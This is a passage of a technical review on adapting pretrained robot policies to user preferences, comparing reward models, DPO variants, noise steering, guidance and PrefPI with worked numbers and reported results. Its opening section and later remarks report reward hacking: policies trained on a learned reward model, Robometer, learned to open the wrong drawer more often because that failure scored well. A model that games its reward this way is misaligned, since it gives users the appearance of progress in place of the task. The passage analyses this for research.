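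Adding a reward for finishing the task would help, but a real robot needs a way to tell when it has finished. Learned models can judge success from camera images, but they introduce errors. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that scores the robot from eight video frames. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but runs in which the arm failed and opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came instead from the simulator's record of which drawer had opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

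The problem also occurred on a real arm. Policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of 120 trials, compared with 8% for the original policy. The success rate also rose, from 11% to 18%, so the problem would not be visible from that measure alone.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains how both can rise together. Any outcome that scores above the average of those it can replace becomes more common. For example, suppose success scores 0.8, opening the wrong drawer 0.75 and doing nothing useful 0.1, and the policy initially produces these outcomes 17%, 14% and 69% of the time. With α = 0.5, the rates become about 36%, 27% and 36%. Success has the highest reward, but the policy still learns to open the wrong drawer more often because that scores far better than doing nothing useful.

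Standard accuracy checks can miss this. Given one random success and one random failure by the original policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, that dropped to 54%, barely better than chance. Luo and colleagues suggest checking the pretrained policy's runs for unwanted outcomes that score well before starting any training. In a block-stacking task, they used this check to predict which of three layouts would cause trouble. Training then raised the rate of wrong-block stacks from 20% to 69% in that layout but did not raise it in the other two.

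A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't ensure that it moves in the right direction. Luo and colleagues found that policies trained on Robometer ended up about as far from the original policy as those trained on rewards without this fault.

Evidence for the penalty is mixed. For simulated excavators, *ExT* (2025) reports that the penalty reduced forgetting of the original conditions and changed results on new ones by at most 1.3%. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a diffusion policy for navigation did better without it. But that policy was still learning to navigate, so its reward encouraged the original task. The researchers also froze part of the network, which limited forgetting. A reward that covers only a user's preference doesn't protect the original task, so the case for a penalty is stronger there.

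### Learning from preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023 as a way to train language models, skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the two policies:

R(ξ) = α log[ π_new(ξ) / π_pre(ξ) ] + constant

The constant is the same for all trajectories that start from the same situation, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry model:

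P(user picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α [ log(π_new(A)/π_pre(A)) − log(π_new(B)/π_pre(B)) ]))

Training then adjusts the policy itself until the user's recorded answers become probable. For example, with α = 1, an arm might start by taking the wide path 20% of the time and the direct path 80% of the time. Before training, the policy is identical to the original, so the formula gives the user's choice of the wide path a probability of 50%. If training moves both paths to 50%, the wide path becomes 2.5 times as likely as before and the direct path 0.625 times as likely. The first ratio is four times the second, so the probability of the user's choice rises to 80%.

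The formula depends only on how the two ratios compare. If both paths fell to 10%, the wide path's ratio would again be four times the direct path's, and the loss would be just as low. But the arm would spend 80% of its time on motions the user had never compared.

In *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024) observed that preferred and rejected behaviour both became less likely during training, even as the gap between them grew. With no link to the pretrained policy, success at three simulated tasks fell by 42%, 74% and 100% relative to its starting value. The usual form of DPO improved success by 22%, 7% and 61%. Their own version, which adds a term that keeps the policy likely to reproduce its original training data, improved it by 40%, 47% and 59%. A program supplied the preferences and the researchers measured only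 task success, so these results show how DPO can damage a robot's competence, not how well it captures a user's style.

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) scored success and preference separately. Its version of DPO for diffusion policies adds up the log-probabilities of the denoising steps, much as FDPP does. In one simulated task where the policy could pass obstacles on either side, training raised its use of the preferred left side from 20% to 88% and its success rate from 78% to 88%. In a block-pushing task, use of the preferred pushing order rose from 20% to 68%, but success fell from 58% to 53%. The penalty weight involved the same compromise as in FDPP, since a large weight kept the policy close to its old behavior and a very small one led to rough motion and collisions.

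Ordinary DPO did about as well as *RoDiF* when all the labels were correct. When the researchers reversed some of them, *RoDiF* did better because it lets the policy contradict a set fraction of the labels. With 30% reversed, its policy still chose the preferred side 84% of the time. But the designer has to guess the error rate beforehand, and the method worked best when the guess matched the true rate or slightly exceeded it.

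A label on a whole trajectory also doesn't show which part the user liked. Vatsa and colleagues assume that every moment of the preferred trajectory is better than the matching moment of the rejected one, which is often false. An arm may lift the mug equally well in both trajectories and move differently only as it passes the laptop, but training would still favour the lift from the preferred trajectory.

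VLAs that represent motions as discrete tokens add another difficulty, because a token's probability gives little information about how far the resulting motion is from the right one. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) corrects for this by adjusting the weight of each example. It uses the same ratio of policies as its reward, but learns from single actions marked good or bad instead of pairs.

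### Folding clothes the way the user likes

Some of the best real-world evidence on these methods comes from cloth folding. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) taught one or two robot arms to fold each of three garments in three ways. Their method, RKO, starts with a policy that folds the garment in one style and trains it on 60 demonstrations of the style the user wants and 60 of a style the user dislikes.

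For each demonstration, RKO compares how well the new and original policies predict the noise added to the actions. A smaller error means that the policy is more likely to produce those actions. Training rewards the new policy for reducing its error on liked demonstrations and raising it on disliked ones. The paper's formula for the difference between the two policies' errors has the sign reversed. RKO follows an earlier method, KTO, in not needing liked and disliked demonstrations to be paired. It also borrows from another method, RPO, by giving more weight to liked and disliked examples whose camera images look alike, since these are the hardest to tell apart.

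A perfect fold scored 1, with partial credit for each correct pick and place. The researchers ran each policy ten times, and the table averages the results over the three folding styles. The baseline is an ordinary diffusion policy trained only on the liked demonstrations.

| Garment | Baseline | DPO | RPO | KTO | RKO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Sleeves | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
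| T-shirt | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

RKO beat the baseline in all nine combinations of garment and style, which suggests that disliked demonstrations are worth using. Its lead over the simpler KTO came entirely from the trousers. DPO did no better than the baseline on average. Scores varied widely between attempts, so small gaps are weak evidence. Even RKO's lead over the baseline is uncertain, with a statistical test giving an 87% chance that it is real for trousers and 70% for sleeves.

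The score doesn't separate task success from preference satisfaction. An arm that drops a sleeve and one that folds it in the disliked style both lose points. The method also takes more work from the user than choosing between trajectories. Sixty demonstrations of 24 to 29 seconds each take nearly half an hour of steering the robot, not counting resets. With only 20 liked demonstrations on one trouser task, RKO did worst of all the methods. The user may not need to record the disliked demonstrations, since those made for someone with different tastes could be reused.

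### Adapting to one group of users after another

A policy may also have to adapt repeatedly as new people start using it. *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies* (Miao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Diff-UAPA, which updates a diffusion policy on preferences from successive groups of users, again without a reward function. The method assumes that people choose according to regret, which is how far each option falls short of the best available behaviour. A Beta prior, which describes how likely each value of a probability is before new data are considered, reduces the influence of groups that contradict one another.

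A Beta prior acts like a set of earlier answers. Suppose the prior is equivalent to eight answers for the wide path and two for the direct one, and a new group then gives two for the wide path and three for the direct. The estimated preference for the wide path falls from 80% to 67%. The new answers alone would have put it at 40%. Miao and colleagues report that Diff-UAPA worked in simulation and on real robots with a range of preferences.

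This kind of caution suits a company that updates one policy for everybody better than it suits adapting a policy to individual users. Hurried and careful users disagree for good reasons, and treating their disagreement as noise could produce a compromise that neither group wants.

### What a reusable reward is worth

Skipping the reward model makes adaptation simpler. DPO and RKO can train on recorded behaviour, while FDPP needs new trials to train the policy on its reward. Skipping it also leaves one fewer network to fit, and no separate model whose errors the policy can exploit. But the policy can still drift towards behaviour that nobody has judged, as Shan and colleagues found.

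Using DPO instead of a reward model mainly gives up a way to score new behaviour without asking the user again. FDPP can use its 1,024 labels to keep training the policy on motions that no one has compared, although the scores become unreliable far from the labelled states. A reward model can also be easier to check. Chen and colleagues mapped their Push-T reward and saw low values in the forbidden corner before training the policy. After DPO, the simplest way to check what the policy has learned is to run it.

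A reward model is also useful when the manufacturer replaces the pretrained policy. It can score the new policy's behaviour straight away if it relies on things both policies affect, such as the mug's distance from the laptop. The manufacturer could instead run DPO again on the user's stored answers, but those compare motions that the old policy made and the new one may never make.

DPO provides an implicit reward, which scores a trajectory by how much more likely it is under the adapted policy than under the original. Computing this score requires keeping both policies and calculating the trajectory's likelihood under each, which is difficult for diffusion policies. The score also applies to a particular robot's actions, so a robot with a different arm could not use it directly, even for the same task of carrying a mug past a laptop.

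## Adapting without retraining the pretrained policy

FDPP, DPO and RKO all change the weights that hold the robot's skills. Methods that freeze those weights can instead apply the user's preference through the noise the policy starts from, the steps that turn noise into actions, an extra input, a correction to the finished actions, or a score that the user requests.

### Why leave the weights alone

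Retraining can damage skills the robot already has. FDPP's Push-T policy, for example, learned to avoid a corner but failed at its task more often. Retraining may also be unnecessary. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLS* that pretrained policies often have the right motor skills and lack only a way to adapt them to the situation. An arm that already takes the wide path past the laptop one time in five does not need to learn it.

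It is also hard to know when to stop retraining. Ng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Embedding Adaptation for Human Preference Alignment in Diffusion Planners*, fine-tuned models for simulated walking robots on preference labels. Performance peaked at about 5,000 updates and fell rapidly after 30,000. The performance of their own method, which did not change the weights, stayed fairly steady.

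Freezing the policy also saves storage when there are many users. *π0* has 3.3 billion weights, so a separate copy for each user would take 6.6 GB at two bytes per weight, whereas Ng and colleagues store two lists of 16 numbers per user. Training can need less memory too. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) adapted *π0* using a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, while low-rank fine-tuning needs at least 22.5 GB and full fine-tuning 70 GB. *π0* itself ran on a remote server, so the 8 GB covers only the adaptation. The method doesn't need access to the weights, so it could also adapt a model that a company keeps private.

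The adaptation is easy to undo because the robot can drop what was added for a user. A robot in a shared home could also switch between a hurried user and a careful one by swapping one user's additions for the other's.

Low-rank corrections like *FLoRA*'s share some of these advantages, since a system can store them separately and switch them off. The main argument for freezing the policy is therefore that it protects the robot's skills. That protection is partial, because a frozen network can still act badly if it receives unusual inputs or if something alters its output.

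### Choosing the starting noise

The random noise that a diffusion policy starts from can determine whether the arm takes the direct path or the wide one. If the policy adds no fresh noise in later steps, the same observation and starting noise always produce the same actions. Wagenmaker and colleagues use this property in DSRL (diffusion steering via reinforcement learning), which trains a small second policy to choose the noise:

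w = π_noise(O), then A = π_pre(O, w)

Here O is the observation, w is the starting noise and A is the resulting action sequence. Suppose the noise were a single number, and the arm took the wide path whenever it was below −0.84. Random draws would produce the wide path 20% of the time. For a careful user, the noise policy could learn to choose −1.2 every time.

The full version of DSRL learns by repeating three updates:

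1. An action critic learns to predict the total future reward of taking actions A after observing O. Its training target is r + γQ(O′, A′), where r is the reward just received, Q(O′, A′) is the critic's own prediction for the next observation and actions, and γ is a discount slightly below 1.
2. A noise critic learns to give each noise w the score that the action critic gives to the actions produced from w.
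3. The noise policy moves towards noise that the noise critic scores highly.

With two critics, the robot needs fewer trials because many starting noises lead to nearly the same actions. Once the robot has tried those actions, the noise critic can score every noise that produces them. On one simulated task, a simpler version with no separate action critic needed about twice as much experience. Wagenmaker and colleagues still used the simpler version on real robots.

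The noise must also stay within a range that the policy was trained on. DSRL therefore limits each number in the noise to between −b and b, where b is usually between 1 and 3 when the robot learns from new trials. For *π0*, which plans 50 steps of 32 numbers each, the noise policy outputs 32 numbers and repeats them for every step.

DSRL raised a real arm's success at putting a cube in a bowl from 2 out of 10 attempts to 9 out of 10 after about 40 practice episodes. With *π0*, it raised success at turning on a toaster from 5 out of 20 to 18 out of 20 after 80 episodes. In these experiments, the robot received a reward only for completing the task. To adapt to a user, DSRL would need a reward model learned from the user's answers.

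That reward would also have to cover task success, even with a frozen policy. *π0* initially failed at the toaster in 15 of 20 attempts, so many starting noises lead to failure. A reward for the preference alone could train DSRL to choose those noises. *OGPO* (2026) describes a DSRL variant that could help because it also trains the noise policy to imitate successful attempts.

DSRL can only choose among behaviours that the pretrained policy already produces. If the wide path required noise below −3, it would appear in about 0.1% of random draws, and a limit of 1.5 would rule it out. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained on narrow data may offer too few options, and that they have no clear way to predict how much a policy can improve. Rho and colleagues use retraining for behaviours that the pretrained policy does not produce.

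### Guiding the sampling steps

Guidance changes the actions while the policy is still generating them. In *PreferenceFlow*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested it on π0.5, a flow-matching VLA, using human corrections as preference data. An operator took over briefly when the robot needed correcting. The system cut the operator's actions into overlapping ten-step windows, each lasting a third of a second. For each window, it generated the actions the frozen policy would have taken from the same starting point and labelled the operator's actions as preferred.

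A preference model F learns from these pairs under the Bradley–Terry model. When the robot acts, F adjusts each step of the flow:

A(τ+δ) = A(τ) + δ [v + λ∇F(O, Â)], where Â = A(τ) + (1−τ)v

Here τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for finished actions, δ is the step size, and v is the velocity the frozen policy predicts. The preference model was trained only on finished actions, so the system first estimates the finished sequence Â by continuing in a straight line. The gradient ∇F is the direction in which the preference score rises fastest, and λ sets how strongly to follow it.

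For example, suppose one number in the action sequence is 1.0 at τ = 0.5, with a velocity of 0.4. The estimate of its final value is 1.2. If the gradient there is 0.5 and λ is 2, the velocity rises to 1.4. With a step size of 0.1, the number moves to 1.14 instead of 1.04. Setting λ to zero restores the original policy.

The ranking loss only requires the operator's actions to score higher than the robot's, so the scores can become arbitrarily steep and can change the robot's behaviour where it was already doing well. To limit these effects, Tang and colleagues add one penalty for very large gradients and another for any gradient near actions from expert demonstrations.

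The guided policy was tested on plugging in an Ethernet cable, a USB connector, a SATA connector and a charger, with 50 trials per task. Its mean success rate was 90.5%, compared with 69% for the frozen policy and 84.5% for a policy fine-tuned on the operator's corrections. Guidance used 50 intervention episodes per task, each with 2 to 5 seconds of human control. With ten episodes per task, the mean success rate was 78.5%.

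These results measure task success rather than personal taste, since any user would want the plug to go in. Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned all the policy's weights on 50 demonstrations of each task before freezing it, so it was not a general-purpose policy.

Their further tests show how guidance can harm a frozen policy. At the same guidance strength, success fell to 5% without the penalty near expert demonstrations and to 15% without the penalty on large gradients. Weakening the guidance brought success back up to 74.5% and 81%, respectively. When the researchers randomly reversed preference labels, success was 63.5%, worse than with no guidance.

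A simpler method using the same preference model did about as well, with 92% success. At each decision, the robot generated five action sequences and carried out the one with the highest score. This keeps the robot within the range of actions the policy generates, but it works only if at least one of the five is good. If each sample were a whole path past the laptop, and 20% of paths were wide, five samples would include a wide one 67% of the time. If only 1% were wide, the chance would fall to 5%.

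For evidence on personal preferences, Ye, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Diff*, used guidance on a robot that washes a person's arm. Users could set a limit on contact force or name an area to avoid. The system turns each request into a penalty. For an area to avoid, it is

J = Σ max(0, m − d)²

where d is the distance from the area at each point of the planned motion and m is a safety margin. With a margin of 5 cm, a point 3 cm away adds 4 to the penalty and a point 6 cm away adds nothing. At each denoising step, the system adds a multiple of the penalty's gradient to the predicted noise. The policy then subtracts that noise, which moves the motion away from the area. The system also retrieves a recorded motion from a similar situation and uses it to steer the policy towards a suitable style.

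Eleven people rated the comfort of the robot's touch at 4.42 out of 5 with *RAG-Diff* and 3.09 with an older guidance method. They rated its adaptation to their preferences at 4.29 and 1.82, respectively. The older method's low adaptation score is unsurprising, since it used a fixed force limit and could not respond to new requests. In simulated bathing, the older method reduced violations but also lowered success from 62% to 54%. *RAG-Diff* raised success to 74% while reducing violations by about as much or more.

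Ye and colleagues' method relies on users to state their limits, so it needs no comparisons for preferences that people can put into words or numbers. Liu and colleagues go further by having a vision-language model write the scoring function as code, with no training. They tested this on changed scenes and instructions, but not on personal preferences.

### Fitting a small code for each user

A policy can also take the preference as an extra input. Ng and colleagues use a preference latent embedding, a short list of numbers that stands for a user's style. Their model generates a planned sequence of states and actions.

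The code has to be meaningful before any user arrives. In pretraining, the model learns to generate a missing segment of a recorded trajectory. A small network summarises the rest of the trajectory in a code of 16 numbers between 0 and 1, and the model uses this code to help generate the segment. As a result, similar trajectories tend to get similar codes.

When a user arrives, the system freezes the model and searches for codes that would produce the trajectories they chose and rejected. Ng and colleagues call this preference inversion. It minimises

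L = ‖ε − ε_pre(ξ_win, z_win, k)‖² + ‖ε − ε_pre(ξ_lose, z_lose, k)‖²

where ξ_win and ξ_lose are the chosen and rejected trajectories with noise ε added, k is the denoising step and ε_pre is the frozen model's prediction of the noise. Only the codes z_win and z_lose change. To generate new behaviour, the model combines its two predictions:

prediction = ε_pre(z_win) + u [ε_pre(z_win) − ε_pre(z_lose)]

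The second term pushes away from the rejected style. Ng and colleagues set u to 0.02 and add another term that strengthens the influence of both codes.

Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this loss doesn't use information about which trajectory beat which. A medium-width path that beats the direct path but loses to the wide one appears among both the chosen and the rejected examples. If the system picks pairs at random and the user never errs, the average chosen trajectory ranks only at the 67th percentile of what the user saw. The code z_win therefore describes what the user tends to choose, which may fall well short of what they like best. Pushing away from z_lose should help, but it improved scores by only about 1% to 3%.

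With 10 to 100 labelled pairs, the method beat fine-tuning on six datasets from simulated walking and running robots, and its lead was largest with the fewest labels. Several other methods made the model worse when labels were few. But a program labelled each pair by choosing the trajectory with the higher task reward, so these tests mainly measured competence.

In a smaller test that came closer to personal taste, three people each labelled 100 pairs of simulated walking motions, all of them successful. One wanted gentle hopping with fairly fast strides, and another wanted an upright body. The participants chose this method's results as the best match for their descriptions far more often than those of the two strongest alternatives. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the test involved only three people and no physical robot. The method also requires a model that learned during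 pretraining to use the codes, so a company could not just add it to an existing policy.

### Correcting the finished actions

Another option is to adjust the actions the policy chooses. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, did this with a method called PbARL. It starts with a frozen policy and a reward model already trained on the user's comparisons. It then trains a conditional variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses an action into a code and another rebuilds the action from that code. Both networks also use the robot's current state as input.

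Training uses the following steps:

1. The frozen policy runs, and the system samples ten actions in each state, ordered from most to least probable.
2. The autoencoder rebuilds each action.
3. The reward model ranks the rebuilt actions by how well they suit the user.
4. Training pulls each action towards the one that holds the same position in the user's ranking. The policy's most probable action therefore moves towards the user's favourite.

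Training also uses three other losses. One discourages large changes to the actions, one keeps the codes well organised, and one trains a small extra network, used only during training, to predict the robot's next state.

The paper gives the loss for changing an action as d + max(0, 1 − d), where d is the squared size of the change. This equals 1 for every d below 1, so the loss as printed discourages large changes but doesn't favour tiny changes over moderate ones.

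Wang and colleagues tested PbARL on simulated robots that fed a person, helped them drink and scratched an itch. Simulated neutral, cautious and impatient users each answered 5,000 queries per task. PbARL lowered task success by 2 to 8 percentage points, while fine-tuning the policy directly on the reward model lowered it by 11 to 22. PbARL also scored higher on preferences in eight of the nine combinations of task and user.

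The preference scores came from the same reward model that guided training, so they do not show whether either method exploited that model's errors. The fine-tuned policy was also trained for 100,000 steps, compared with 15 million for the autoencoder.

In a study with a real feeding arm, eight people each gave 200 labels, mostly by watching videos. They rated PbARL higher than both the original policy and the fine-tuned one for personalisation and overall satisfaction. They found the fine-tuned policy more personalised than the original but were no more satisfied with it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuned policy losing skill, such as by stopping the spoon too far from the mouth.

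More recent work on diffusion and flow policies often intervenes before the actions are complete. Wagenmaker and colleagues compared DSRL with two methods that adjust or select finished actions from *π0*. Neither method raised the success rate much on two simulated tasks, while DSRL raised it from about 20% to nearly 100% on one of them. The comparison did not include PbARL. PbARL would be harder to use with diffusion policies because it ranks actions by probability, which is difficult to calculate for these policies.

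### Asking the policy for a score

Some policies learn in advance to adjust their behaviour on request. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), annotators compare two trajectories on several named qualities, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. They can say that one trajectory was faster and the other more careful without having to decide which was better overall.

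Torne and colleagues train one reward model for all axes, using the same cross-entropy loss as before and adding the axis's name as an input. The model scores every recorded trajectory on each axis. They convert these scores to standard deviations above or below the average and put them in the policy's prompt. For carrying a mug, the prompt might include "speed: −0.5, distance from laptop: 1.5". The policy learns to imitate both good and bad trajectories, each labelled with its scores. At run time, a user can request different behaviour by changing the numbers.

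Torne and colleagues tested this on a real arm that set a table, plated toast, folded shorts and put a cube in a chosen bowl. The method averaged 75% success, compared with 37% for the next best method, which imitated demonstrations and successful attempts. A policy trained on a single overall preference reached 34%, even with many more annotator comparisons to make up for having only one label per pair. Each method had 20 trials per task.

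Changing the numbers also let users steer the trained policy. The arm put the cube in the requested bowl 81% of the time. In a simulated task with two pegs, the training data contained fast and slow motions to the left peg but only slow ones to the right. When asked for both speed and the right peg, the policy moved faster than any right-peg motion in the data. It succeeded every time and took about 253 steps, compared with 396 for a policy trained on overall preferences.

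In the paper's detailed results, policies trained on overall preferences reached each peg at least 89% of the time, although the paper describes its own method, Freeform Preference Learning, as the only one that could steer the policy to either peg. The method's advantage on that task was mainly speed, so the cube task is better evidence of steering.

All the training happens before the new user arrives. For each real task, annotators compared 239 to 325 pairs of trajectories, and Torne and colleagues then fine-tuned all of π0.5's weights. Collecting several judgements per pair took less time per label than asking for overall preferences, because annotators watched each pair only once. In the toast task, 295 pairs produced 1,477 labels.

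A new user could then adjust the robot without answering any queries, if they knew which numbers to request. Torne and colleagues chose these numbers by hand and leave automating this to future work. The list of axes is also fixed after training. In the toast task, annotators wrote 41 different labels, but the policy's prompt used only five.

### Comparing costs and limits

The table compares the five methods, but it does not show which is most efficient because the user input comes from different tasks and kinds of feedback.

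| Method | Input in the experiments | Extra computation at run time | How far behaviour can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSRL | Success or failure on 40 to 150 real attempts per task | One small network chooses the noise | To actions the policy can produce from ordinary noise |
| PreferenceFlow | Up to 50 intervention episodes per task | A gradient calculation at every sampling step | Beyond the policy's usual actions if guidance is strong, but with a risk of failure |
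| Preference Latent Embeddings | 10 to 100 comparisons | Up to three predictions per denoising step instead of one | To styles the codes can express after pretraining |
| PbARL | 5,000 simulated answers per task and user type, or 200 from each real user | One pass through a small autoencoder | To new actions, though training discourages large changes |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 239 to 325 compared pairs per real task, before the user arrives | A slightly longer prompt | To new combinations of the named axes |

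For a user with little time, Preference Latent Embeddings and Freeform Preference Learning look most promising, but both require a specially trained policy. DSRL can work with an existing diffusion or flow policy, but it needs many attempts on the robot, each with a reward. If a learned model provides that reward, the user also has to answer enough queries to train the model.

Extra computation at run time matters most when a robot has to react quickly. DSRL and PbARL add only a small calculation to each decision. PreferenceFlow and Preference Latent Embeddings add computation to every sampling step, though the delay also depends on the policy's number of steps and the size of its network.

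How much the robot's behaviour can change depends on the pretrained policy as well as the method. Suppose a user wants the arm to carry a mug low over the table. DSRL can help only if some ordinary starting noise already leads to a low path. Preference Latent Embeddings need low paths in the pretraining data, and Freeform Preference Learning also needs an annotator to have named height as an axis. PreferenceFlow and PbARL could push the arm lower than the policy normally goes, but the policy may be unable to finish the task from there.

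## Preferred behaviour that the pretrained policy rarely produces

A user can only choose among the motions that the robot shows. If the arm takes the wide path past the laptop in 1% of its runs, the chance of seeing that path at least once in a batch of 40 runs is 33%. If it takes the path in 0.1% of its runs, the chance is 4%. When the path doesn't appear, a user who prefers it can only pick the least bad of the others.

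Rho and colleagues describe this limit with the term effective support, which is the set of behaviours that a policy produces with more than negligible probability:

effective support = { τ : p(τ) ≥ ε }

Here p(τ) is the probability density that the policy gives to trajectory τ, and ε is a small threshold. The definition needs a threshold because the starting noise of a diffusion policy can take any value, so few motions have a density of exactly zero. Rho and colleagues don't fix a value for ε. They plot the robot's paths before and after adaptation and show that the two sets barely overlap. Such plots are rough evidence, since a motion missing from 40 runs could still occur up to about 7% of the time.

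A user may want the mug carried at 20 cm when no run goes above 12 cm. Asking the user about single moments, as FDPP did in Push-T, wouldn't help here, because none of those moments would show the mug at 20 cm.

Steering a frozen policy doesn't help much either. *LoRN* (2026), which steers policies through their starting noise, acknowledges that this cannot teach a missing skill. In experiments on real arms in *TMRL* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the pretrained policy was supposed to put a sausage in a pot but reached for a carrot almost every time. DSRL, which learns to choose the starting noise, failed to learn this task and two others.

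### One round of PrefPI

PrefPI, the method that Rho and colleagues propose, uses small improvements as stepping stones. If the user picks the highest of several low carries, the next batch should be slightly higher on average and give the user better options. Each round has five steps:

1. The current policy performs the task, 40 times per round in the VLA simulations.
2. The user selects the runs they like best. In the simulations these were the top 40% of the successful runs.
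3. A preferred branch of the policy trains on the selected runs, keeping the 40 most recent.
4. A general branch trains on every successful run collected so far, which helps to preserve variety.
5. The robot combines the two branches, exaggerating the difference between them, and this combination becomes the policy for the next round.

The branches share one network. For a VLA, their inputs differ only by a short marker before the instruction, which switches on the preferred branch. Training changes about 14% of the model's weights, so PrefPI is a form of retraining.

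The technique in the last step is classifier-free guidance, which comes from image generation. At each step from noise to actions, the policy follows the velocity

v = v_general + w (v_preferred − v_general)

where w is the guidance strength. Setting w to 0 gives the general branch and setting it to 1 gives the preferred branch. Rho and colleagues use 5 for VLAs. If the general branch predicts 0.4 for some number and the preferred branch predicts 0.5, the policy uses 0.9, which is further in the preferred direction than either.

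### Why stronger guidance should help

Rho and colleagues justify the method with an idealised argument about whole trajectories. Let U(τ) be how much the user likes a trajectory, a number that the robot never sees. The user picks the best m of N runs, so a run is selected if fewer than m of the others are better. If F is the share of the policy's runs that are no better than this one, its chance of selection is

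g = Σ C(N−1, j) (1−F)^j F^(N−1−j), summed from j = 0 to m−1

where C(N−1, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs from the other N−1. For example, when the user picks two runs out of five, a run that beats 80% of what the policy produces has an 82% chance of selection, while an average one has a 31% chance. A better run never has a lower chance than a worse one.

By Bayes' rule, the selected runs follow the distribution p(τ)g(U(τ)), rescaled to add up to one. Ideal guidance takes the ratio between this distribution and the original, raises it to the power w, and multiplies the original by the result:

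p_w(τ) ∝ p(τ) g(U(τ))^w

Suppose the arm has three paths past the laptop and the user wants as much clearance as possible.

| Path | Clearance | Original probability p | Chance of selection g | Probability at w = 1 | Probability at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 cm | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| Medium | 25 cm | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Wide | 40 cm | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.49 |

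At w = 1, the three products of p and g are 0.06, 0.21 and 0.10, and dividing each by their sum, 0.37, gives the probabilities. At w = 3, the products are 0.0006, 0.1029 and 0.1. Average clearance rises from 17.5 cm to 26.6 cm at w = 1 and 32.3 cm at w = 3.

The average can't fall as w rises, because

d E[U] / dw = Cov( U, log g(U) ) ≥ 0

The covariance of U and log g(U) measures whether they rise together. Both rise, or at least never fall, as the user likes a trajectory more, so their covariance can't be negative. Increasing w therefore shifts probability towards trajectories that are more likely to be selected, which are the ones the user likes better. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) had already made this kind of argument for actions with known values in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*. Rho and colleagues extended it to a user's selections.

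Random mistakes by the user slow progress, but the result still holds as long as better runs are at least as likely to be chosen as worse ones. If mistakes changed the selection chances in the table to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, average clearance at w = 3 would be 26.4 cm instead of 32.3 cm.

### What the proof doesn't cover

The formula only reweights paths the policy can already produce. If a path has zero probability, multiplying by g^w leaves it at zero, however large w is. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) derives the same limit for a method that steers a frozen policy by adding fixed offsets to its internal action tokens.

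In theory, guidance can make a path more common even if the pretrained policy rarely produces it. If the arm took a very wide path 0.01% of the time, and the user always selected it when it appeared, guidance at w = 3 would raise its share to about 0.05%. But this assumes that the preferred branch represents the path accurately, and a user who watches 40 runs will almost certainly not see it. The branch learns from at most 16 newly selected runs per round. Whether it can produce paths unlike those runs depends on how the network generalises, which the proof doesn't address.

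As a simple example, suppose carrying heights follow a bell curve with an average of 15 cm and a standard deviation of 1 cm. The top 40% of runs average about 16 cm. Under the exact formula, increasing w to 5 barely raises this average, because the best runs already have a selection chance close to 1, and 1 to any power is still 1. But if the two branches learn bell curves of equal width, centred on 15 cm and 16 cm, guidance with w = 5 moves the centre to 15 + 5 × 1 = 20 cm, far higher than in any run.

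There is evidence that guidance goes beyond the formula in practice. Frans and colleagues labelled actions only as good or bad, so in theory w should have made no difference, but changing it still improved their results. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) worked out the exact effect of guidance in a simplified model. It magnifies the differences between the branches and concentrates the outputs around a single point. They saw both effects in large image generators. In a robot, magnifying the differences could produce new behaviour, but concentrating the outputs could leave the user with less variety to choose from in the next round.

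Going beyond the formula also loses the formula's guarantee. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) describes earlier theoretical work in which strong guidance turned small prediction errors into samples far outside the target distribution. In PrefPI's simulations, the user never selects a failed run, so g is zero for failures and the ideal guided policy would never fail. The actual policy failed more often as steering became more aggressive.

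Guidance may also be a poor way to handle unfamiliar situations. Hong and colleagues tried it on two simulated tasks outside the training data, and it did much worse than their main method. That method blurs the policy's inputs so that the policy can use actions from similar situations. But they didn't retrain the two branches between rounds, as PrefPI does, and they were looking for successful actions rather than a preferred style.

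*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general limit. A policy that copies a small set of demonstrations can give zero probability to an action it needs, and practising with that policy then never shows whether the action works. The proof treats every action as separate, even ones as similar as carrying a mug at 15 cm and at 16 cm, whereas PrefPI depends on such similarities.

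Gradual change suits preferences such as height and speed, which can increase a little at a time. An arm that always passes in front of the laptop can't gradually switch to passing behind it, because the paths in between go through the laptop. Rho and colleagues tested PrefPI beyond the effective support only on preferences that allow gradual change.

### Results on real and simulated robots

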